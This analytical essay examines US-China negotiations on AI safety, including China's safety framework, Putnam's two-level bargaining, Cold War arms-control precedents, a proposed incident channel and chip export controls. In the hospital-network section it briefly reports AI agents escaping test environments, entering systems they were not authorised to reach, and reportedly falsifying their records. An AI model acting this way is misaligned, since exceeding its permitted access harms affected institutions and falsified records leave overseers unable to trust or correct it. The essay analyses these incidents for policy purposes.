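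The framework is voluntary, but it feeds into standards that companies may have to follow. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by late 2025. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A new TC260 working group on AI safety has since started drafting more standards.

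Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience was Chinese, even though an English translation came out with it. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards.

In 2021 a science ministry advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Xi asked for the same thing in Shanghai in July 2026. He may have taken the idea from Xue's committee, but the State Council had already asked for controllable AI in 2017, and few officials anywhere would disagree. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a binding rule included a specific proposal, such as the circuit breakers.

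### Where ideas get stuck

Economic growth is the most common obstacle. ChatGPT alarmed Chinese leaders because it showed how far ahead the Americans were. The leaders had recently spent two years cracking down on China's own technology companies, and they decided to ease off. The CAC's first draft of its generative AI rules was restrictive, but the final version of July 2023 gave development and safety equal weight. At about the same time, according to Sheehan, the leadership quietly asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy. The NDRC also leads the effort to spread AI through the economy, so anyone who wants to slow a product must persuade an agency whose main job is growth.

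The effect is visible in the 2025 framework, which clearly describes the danger of open models but proposes only that developers and testers do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to another. A tougher remedy would have contradicted the government's support for open models. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China still gives development more weight than risk, both in practice and in official statements.

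Rivalry between agencies delays ideas or moves them to people with different priorities. The science ministry began the push for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry had taken the lead by the time a regulation on AI came out in 2025. The contest over CnAISDA lasted months and ended in a network that let the government avoid choosing a winner. Outsiders know little about these contests, and Sheehan calls parts of his account informed speculation.

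If Xi takes up an idea, as he did in April 2025 with planning for AI emergencies, the whole bureaucracy has to respond. But if he isn't interested, scientists have no independent legislature or opposition party to turn to. They can still write standards, but these are useful only as long as they don't conflict with his higher priorities.

Sheehan notes that the Chinese best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or desire to. The CAC, for example, reports to a party commission led by Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, but has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

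### Putnam's two tables

In his 1988 paper *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam explained why disagreements inside one country matter to another. He described negotiators as playing at two tables at once, one with foreigners and one with the people at home who must accept the result. A country's win-set is all the agreements its own decision-makers would accept, and a deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. Acceptance can come without a vote in parliament, and in China it means getting past whoever can block the deal.

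Putnam's main case was the 1978 Bonn summit, where Western and Japanese leaders agreed on a package of economic and energy policies. In each of the main countries, some officials already wanted what foreign governments were asking for but were too weak to win without outside pressure. Chinese scientists who want stricter testing could play a similar part if Washington also asked for it.

In a hypothetical example, the United States and China negotiate how much China will disclose about its AI systems, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). The United States needs at least 2 for the deal to be worth having. Chinese scientists would accept up to 8, diplomats up to 5 and the security agencies up to 3. New American sanctions would lower the security agencies' limit to 1 and leave the others unchanged.

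| How China decides | China's limit | Possible deals | Possible deals after sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every body has a veto | 3 | 2 to 3 | None |
| The leader takes the middle view | 5 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| The leader follows the scientists | 8 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |

If each body has a veto, the most reluctant one sets the limit on what China can accept. Raising the scientists' limit from 8 to 10 would therefore make no new deals possible. China could accept more if all three bodies had a limit of 5 than it can with the scientists at 8 and the security agencies at 3, so the range of views makes a deal harder in this case. A range of views helps only if the people who are open to cooperation have influence. If the leader instead takes the middle view, sanctions that anger only the security agencies make no difference, but sanctions that also lower the diplomats' limit to 1 end the deal.

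The low limit for the security agencies is plausible. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint testing would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies and sensitive government data. The agencies would probably consider any inspection of a model's weights or code unacceptable. Without inspection, however, each side would have trouble checking the other's promises, so the disclosures that are easiest to agree on may be the least useful.

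Putnam also noticed that a small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that could be approved at home, can be an advantage in negotiations. If the Americans know that China can accept only small concessions, they have to settle for little, whereas they could press for more if its limit were higher. Beijing therefore has a reason to exaggerate how stubborn its security agencies are and to keep its more cooperative scientists away from the bargaining. As a result, Americans who hear only from hardliners can't be sure whether those hardliners decide China's position.

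The example treats the United States as one decision-maker, which it isn't. Chinese observers told Geopolitechs that Congress or a future administration could undo whatever the White House agreed to. Putnam called this "involuntary defection", in which domestic opposition makes a government break a promise it meant to keep. A Chinese official who expects this will disclose less, even if the American negotiator is sincere.

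### Who went to Geneva

The Geneva talks of May 2024 are the usual example of sending the wrong people to a meeting. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give much the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adding that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

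The lists of agencies fit this story less neatly, because on paper China sent more agencies with technical responsibilities than the United States did. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, but Sheehan reports that it also included the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, the industry ministry and the party's foreign affairs commission. As far as he knows, the American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

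After the talks, Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation leaned towards diplomats and general policy officials. But the delegates' instructions probably mattered at least as much as their training. Even an engineer from the CAC would have raised chip controls if instructed to. As far as outsiders know, the people in China who would accept the most disclosure had no say in those instructions.

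In Geneva, Beijing also wanted to talk about chips, a second issue that the invented example leaves out. The two sides never got as far as bargaining over disclosure, so the talks didn't fail because China's limit on disclosure was too low. Putnam thought that adding an issue could sometimes rescue a negotiation, because people at home will accept an unwelcome term in return for something they value. Washington refused that trade in 2024, and Singer thinks it should refuse again. His view is reasonable if chips are the main source of the American lead, but it means American negotiators must offer Chinese officials some other reason to disclose more.

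MacCarthy and Schonander point out that when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, neither made his own restraint depend on the other's. The agreement also didn't require either side to disclose anything, so even a security agency unwilling to share any information could have accepted it.

### The delegations of 2026

The people in charge in 2026 have more power. Bessent's usual counterpart in economic talks is He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member who once ran the NDRC. They discussed the incident channel in September. By mid-November it was still not working, according to a Reuters report in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the two governments were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Senior officials can agree to a channel in one meeting, but their subordinates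 have to settle what counts as an incident and who takes the calls.

It is less clear which Chinese agency runs the dialogue. Liao Min, a vice finance minister, reportedly helped set it up before the May summit, and MacCarthy and Schonander heard a rumour that Cai Qi might lead the Chinese side. Sheehan thought the NDRC would be a logical choice to lead it and the foreign ministry's arms control department a strong possibility. In the end, the dialogue became part of the trade consultations. The commerce ministry's statement of 24 September lists AI beside tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, and doesn't name the delegates (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

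Four days later, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. The two ministries may have divided the work, or they may be competing for it, as agencies did over CnAISDA. This matters because trade officials can offer tariff concessions in return for something else but know little about testing AI models. MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be hard to carry out without both.

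The presidents met three days after the chip rule of 16 November and, by Bessent's account, still reached their understanding on military AI. This looks like a test of the sanctions in the example, but it is only weak evidence that China's security agencies have no veto, because the understanding required no disclosure. The incident channel does require disclosure, and it wasn't working even before the new rule.

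### The scientists of the Cold War

People who hope that Chinese scientists will change their government's policy often have the Cold War in mind. Emanuel Adler described part of that history in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). Around 1960, a group of American scientists and strategists worked out the theory that two enemies could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. Some of them later advised President Kennedy, and Soviet scientists heard the theory at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Five years later, his government signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Adler thinks the treaty was possible because the theory had spread from the United States to the Soviet Union.

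Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which covers the Soviet side, includes the case of Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. In 1986, during a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, Velikhov helped American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. This suggested that outsiders could verify a test ban. Evangelista found that people with new ideas had difficulty gaining access to the centralised Soviet system, but an adviser who reached the leader could change policy quickly. When the system became more open, opponents could resist such changes more easily.

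Xi's China is similarly centralised. If Evangelista is right, whether Yao or Xue can reach Xi matters more than how many Chinese researchers share Yao's fears. A survey of researchers would not be enough to predict whether policy will change, whether it found widespread fear or little worry.

Some historians would give the scientists less credit. Both governments had reasons to avoid the cost of missile defences in 1972, and Gorbachev may have chosen advisers who already agreed with him. Scientists still matter, because a leader who wants to cut the risk of war needs someone to tell him which weapons to limit and how to check. But if these historians are right, scientists probably succeed mainly with leaders who already want a way out of an arms race. Xi may have less reason to want one than Gorbachev did, because he expects AI to make China richer, while Gorbachev wanted to spend less on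 an arms race that his economy could not afford.

The Soviet physicists also had an authority that China's AI safety scientists mostly lack, because they had built the bomb and the state had no one else to ask. In China, companies build most of the strongest models, and their founders can give the leadership different advice. Singer and colleagues report that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek met Xi within weeks of releasing R1.

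Checking compliance is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons too. A sensor in the ground can detect a nuclear explosion without revealing how the bomb works, but a thorough inspection of an AI model may reveal what its owner wants to protect. Contacts between scientists are also under strain. The United States has put Huang Tiejun's academy, BAAI, on a list of organisations that American companies need a licence to supply, which could discourage cooperation with other members of CnAISDA.

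The Cold War scientists also had more time. The Soviet government accepted limits on missile defences five years after Kosygin had refused them. Tang Jie has given his company two years to work on AI that improves itself, so a Chinese scientist who needed five years to persuade Xi would finish well after that period ended.

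## What the two governments can agree on while they compete

It could take Chinese scientists years to persuade Xi to hold back AI development. The two governments can move faster on agreements that don't require either leader to change his mind about the race. They have made or discussed at least six such agreements.

| Agreement | What each side gives | What each side gains | How a side could exploit it |
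|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | An option it probably never wanted | Less fear that a software fault will start a nuclear war | Let software shape the decision and keep a person only to approve it |
| Humans in major military decisions (November 2026, by Bessent's account) | Some speed in battle, depending on what "major" means | Less risk that machines will escalate a clash | Call its own automated operations minor |
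| Incident channel (agreed September 2026) | Early news of its own failures | Time to limit the damage, and a reason not to retaliate | Pass off an attack as an accident |
| Shared risk terms (proposed) | Some control over the vocabulary | Fewer misunderstandings | Sign the words and keep its own meaning |
| Exchange of testing methods (proposed) | Know-how | Safer models in the rival country | Use the methods to make its own models more capable |
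| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors (under discussion since May 2026) | Some freedom to publish or sell models | Protection from terrorists and criminals | Use the rules against rival companies or domestic critics |

### Humans in charge of weapons

Biden and Xi gave up nothing they wanted when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to MacCarthy and Schonander, each government already thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each side gained a little reassurance that a fault in the other's software could not launch a missile by itself.

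The promise covers only the final decision. Software could still interpret radar signals, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a reply, and a president with minutes to choose might simply accept the recommendation. Sun Chenghao's proposal to add detailed rules for assessing risk could help close this gap. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

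The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is less clear, because Bessent described it to CNBC in three ways. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A warship's defences can fire at an incoming missile within seconds, before anyone approves the shot. A rule about "any" decision would forbid that, while a rule about "major" operations probably would not. Neither government has said which version it accepts or what makes an operation major.

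China's account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which takes the account from Xinhua, mentions human control only of AI in general. The Chinese Defence Ministry has said similar things about weapons, so Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. But without a Chinese text, an American who accused Beijing of breaking the understanding could cite only a television interview.

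Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the narrowest version of the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. On 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Liao supports the understanding but wants clear limits on which decisions stay with people, because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

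Liao also says there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officers from the two countries could write some together without revealing much about their own systems, then use the scenarios to decide what "major" should mean. Either country could also act alone. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment in the US military, whatever China does, though neither has passed.

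### An AI agent in a hospital network

An example makes the incident channel easier to judge. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds software flaws. The agent escapes its test environment, enters a Shanghai hospital's network and shuts down the system that assigns beds.

Something similar has already happened in Australia, an American ally. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

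Either the hospital's technicians or the company's engineers could notice the break-in first. The technicians would see an intruder but might not know that it was an AI agent, that it was American or that nobody had sent it. The company could work out all of this from its records, unless the agent had falsified them, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did in the Hugging Face break-in. Neither government has said publicly whether companies must look for such escapes.

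Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing would probably hear from the hospital, because China already requires organisations to report serious cyber incidents. In the United States, California requires large AI developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. But that is a state law, and the federal government would have to send the warning, so Beijing might know about the intrusion before Washington did. If a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital's systems, it is unclear whether the Chinese regulation would require the developer to report what its agent had done abroad.

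The two governments have not published a threshold for warning each other about an AI incident, and the experts who have suggested one disagree. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would mean a warning as soon as a company discovered that its agent had done this. Officials might then have to report so many harmless intrusions that the other side stopped paying attention. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the accidental shutdown of a hospital. In that case, the warning might arrive only after the harm had happened.

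Triolo suggests staffing the channel with dedicated technical people, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident at a hospital might not qualify. By mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel.

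A crisis hotline also needs someone to answer it. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in ChinaTalk that when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on such a line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

**What to disclose.** A useful warning would probably include when the agent got in, which internet addresses it was using, what its operators had told it to do and how to shut it out. The company could keep the model itself secret, but the warning would still show Chinese officials that the hospital's software had a flaw an AI could exploit, and American hospitals might be running the same software. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. Neither government has published anything on what a warning must contain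 or how the other side should respond.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

An invented example shows how much a warning could help. Suppose Beijing thinks 30% of intrusions like this one are deliberate. It expects Washington to send a warning after 80% of accidents and to falsely call 20% of attacks accidental.

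| What Washington does | Accidents | Attacks | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a warning | 56 | 6 | 6 of 62, or 10% |
| Says nothing | 14 | 24 | 24 of 38, or 63% |

The warning cuts Beijing's suspicion from 30% to 10%, but silence raises it to 63%. Silence raises suspicion only when there is a working channel, so having one means that a government looks guilty if a company fails to notice its own runaway agent.

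That is a good reason to set up domestic reporting first, as Triolo suggests. If companies reported so few accidents that Washington could warn of only 40% of them, and Beijing knew this, Beijing would put the chance of an attack at 18% after a warning and 36% without one, so it would learn much less from whether Washington had warned it.

### Words and tests

The first obstacle to agreement is partly vocabulary. Chinese and American officials both talk about AI that is secure, controllable and reliable, but Kimmel notes that such words can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. If a joint statement used them without defining them, each government could accuse the other of breaking it.

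Xiao suggests borrowing categories from the International AI Safety Report, which sorts the risks of advanced AI into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with a shorter list: AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. The lists mostly overlap, but Xiao's systemic risks also include harm to children and to employment. These subjects, which she thinks may be the least politically sensitive and so the easiest place to show goodwill, are also the furthest from the dangers that brought the two governments together.

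The two delegations could test whether they agree by separately sorting the same past incidents, including the Australian one, into those that deserved a warning and those that didn't, then comparing the results. This would take almost no effort, and each side would learn more about the other's threshold than it could from a definition.

Exchanging testing methods is more demanding. Singer wants the two governments to compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix it before release. He would withhold the ways testers try to make models reveal sensitive data, and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could help somebody build a weapon. A delegation could therefore explain how it recruits testers and scores the results without revealing its most dangerous questions. Singer also wants the US government to work closely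 with AI companies so that its negotiators don't accidentally give away trade secrets.

American researchers can download and test many of the strongest Chinese models without asking anyone, but Chinese researchers can't do the same with the strongest American ones. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and in July 2026 the US government was limiting the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander consider Chinese access so unlikely that they would leave it off the agenda.

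Beijing could still gain from the exchange, because whoever receives a testing method can try it on their own models to see whether it finds anything. Washington would gain if Chinese companies found dangerous abilities before they published a model. The main risk is that a method for finding a model's mistakes also helps engineers make the model more capable. American negotiators who want to protect the country's lead would have to decide which methods are worth sharing despite that risk.

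### Keeping models away from terrorists and criminals

MacCarthy and Schonander report that after the May summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on "best practices" for keeping AI models from non-state actors. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's account, Xi proposed in Washington that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. On this subject, unlike on military AI, both governments have publicly asked for roughly the same thing.

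Xiao suggests that the two countries could agree on kinds of critical infrastructure to protect, make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible, and cooperate against AI-enabled fraud. Global Times reports that they already work together on telecommunications and online fraud, so cooperating against AI-enabled fraud would extend that work.

The two governments may still disagree about who the dangerous people are. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, includes people who spread political rumours among the "hostile forces" that could misuse AI. If an American official agreed to help Beijing prevent "misuse" in general, Beijing could apply the agreement to Chinese dissidents. An agreement limited to specific acts, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's computers, would be safer.

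The larger difficulty is that Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, including criminals. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to stop, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold its industry back. They also point out that the Trump administration's own policy encourages open models. They think the two countries could instead work together on making open models harder to misuse, which is still an unsolved technical problem.

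MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes a stricter remedy. A neutral technical body would set safety standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test models against them. The United States would let American cloud providers and download sites host a foreign open model only if the model had a certificate. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. He thinks the alternative is for each country to ban the other's models, which would be expensive because Chinese open models reportedly account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

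His plan would work better against careless publication than against determined criminals, who could download an uncertified model from a site outside the United States. Cai Cuihong's objection to tests that Washington designs alone would also apply if China relied on the American system. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, partly because it fears the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. If so, Beijing may solve part of the problem without conceding anything to Washington.

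### What thirteen experts expected

Just before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics for the AI dialogue. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety in Track 2 talks. They gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make real progress on it, and one for its value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui and colleagues.

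Both groups thought cooperation on the topics was valuable. The Track 2 experts considered the topics more urgent than the former officials did and thought progress was more feasible on nearly all of them. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility.

| Topic | Above 50% feasible, according to the former officials | Among the leaders for feasibility and value combined |
|---|---|---|
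| Nuclear risk | Yes | Yes |
| Using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software | Yes | No |
| AI's help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats | No | Yes |
| Biosecurity controls on models | No | Yes |
| Risks specific to non-state actors | No | Yes |

Nuclear risk is the only topic in both columns, and the only one on which the governments already had a statement. The three topics at the bottom of the table must rank among the leaders because of their value or the Track 2 experts' optimism. Kimmel still recommends starting with these three, because technical staff can discuss them and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. He would set up a working group to begin with easy exchanges of information and move on to closer cooperation.

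The poll was very small, and Kimmel found the respondents through his own professional contacts and their referrals. If one of the seven officials had changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. The first group was entirely American, and Kimmel doesn't say whether the second included anyone from China.

The gap between the groups is still believable, because they had dealt with different people. People in Track 2 talks meet Chinese experts who have chosen to discuss AI safety. The former officials had dealt with a government that could suspend talks over an unrelated dispute, as Beijing did with its military and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The officials' experience is probably the better guide to what is feasible, although most of it predates models like Mythos, which gave both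 governments a new reason to worry.

### Chips

The rule of 16 November requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could otherwise rent the computing power. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of reports from The Straits Times and CNA.

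China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. China had an obvious way to retaliate. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month. Yet China's account of the Shenzhen meeting left out chips and still called for cooperation on AI safety. Xi said only that the two countries should manage differences they couldn't yet resolve and keep them from escalating.

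Kimmel thinks export controls belong in the economic talks, not the AI dialogue. But the AI dialogue is part of the economic talks. Bessent leads the American side, so Chinese officials are discussing safety with the man whose Treasury Department helped draft the new rule to limit their computing power.

One response would be a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Singer rejects any such deal, along with any grand bargain to end the AI rivalry, which he calls neither realistic nor desirable. He gives little argument for this, but his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan comes closer to supplying one with his idea of "parallel" action, which MacCarthy and Schonander adopt. Under it, each country tests and restrains its own AI because it considers the risks real, never in exchange for something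 the other side does.

There is a strong case for keeping chips and safety measures apart in negotiations. If a deal collapses, Chinese companies keep the chips they have already received, while Beijing can drop a safety promise in a day. The chips would also help China build more powerful models, which are the reason the safety measures are needed. And if Beijing could trade precautions for chips, it would have a reason to delay precautions it might otherwise have taken without getting anything in return.

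Supporters of a trade could reply that Washington already licenses H200 chip sales to China and gets no safety measures in return. Trump also told Fox News in November that he might allow sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer ones had replaced them. If the sales will happen anyway, American negotiators might as well ask for something. But the offer may be worth less than it seems, because a buyer won't accept inspections to get chips it doesn't much want. A Reuters report in AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own supply chain.

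### Promises that are hard to check

In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking in order to give its companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on the thief's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

The two agreements on weapons have a similar weakness. A foreign observer can't see whether a person or a program chose a target, and an army could show inspectors a system that requires human approval, then turn that requirement off after they leave. The agreements may still influence officers who want to follow their government's policy, but they offer little protection against a government that decides to cheat.

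Verification matters less for the other agreements. A country that receives a testing method can try it out, and a country that receives a warning can look for the intruder. If Washington hides an accident in a Chinese hospital, Beijing may find it anyway, so cheating carries some risk. Shared terms need no inspection because they are tested when somebody tries to use them in a dispute.

More ambitious plans need far more verification. Kimmel cites a proposal called Plan A, under which countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He doubts that China would accept, because it is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires and may suspect a covert attempt to contain its rise. He draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity with the United States rather than negotiating limits while it is behind. China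 is only months behind in AI, so if it expects to catch up, it has a reason to put off negotiating there too.

### How far the talks can go

Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI at the APEC summit, which ruled out one route to agreement. In the same speech, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to be very careful in managing its "bad elements". The next day he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us".

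Trump seems to object mainly to worldwide rules. That conflicts with China's wish to make the UN the main channel for governing AI, but it leaves room for an agreement between the two governments. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. He told the reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and he told Fox News that he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". An incident channel would easily meet that condition, but delaying a profitable model might not.

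Chris McGuire doubts that the talks can go much further than September's results. MacCarthy and Schonander had argued in July, and Xiao in early September, that narrow cooperation could continue alongside the rivalry, which partly answers his doubt. Xiao thinks it unrealistic to expect a dialogue to end strategic competition, and wants it to keep competition from causing avoidable crises. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly, without aiming for a binding treaty or even shared norms. They would put off red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

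McGuire and the experts who favour narrow talks disagree less than they seem to. McGuire has written that the talks should aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put modest constraints on American AI. By that measure, what happened in September may well have been close to the most the talks can achieve, since neither government has shown any willingness to accept such constraints from the other. The experts who favour narrow talks want exchanges that constrain neither side, and most of those have barely begun. McGuire wants to tighten export controls but says that doing so would not rule out cooperation with China on AI safety.

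Kimmel raises a different doubt, that both governments may enter even modest talks intending to do nothing, because a dialogue makes them look responsible and can delay binding rules. A staffed telephone line and a published threshold would be good evidence against this, but neither existed by mid-November.

The talks also might not survive a serious quarrel. They have survived one new set of chip restrictions, but both presidents wanted a friendly summit at the time. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan was enough to stop several other dialogues in 2022, and a warning channel would be most useful in that kind of crisis.
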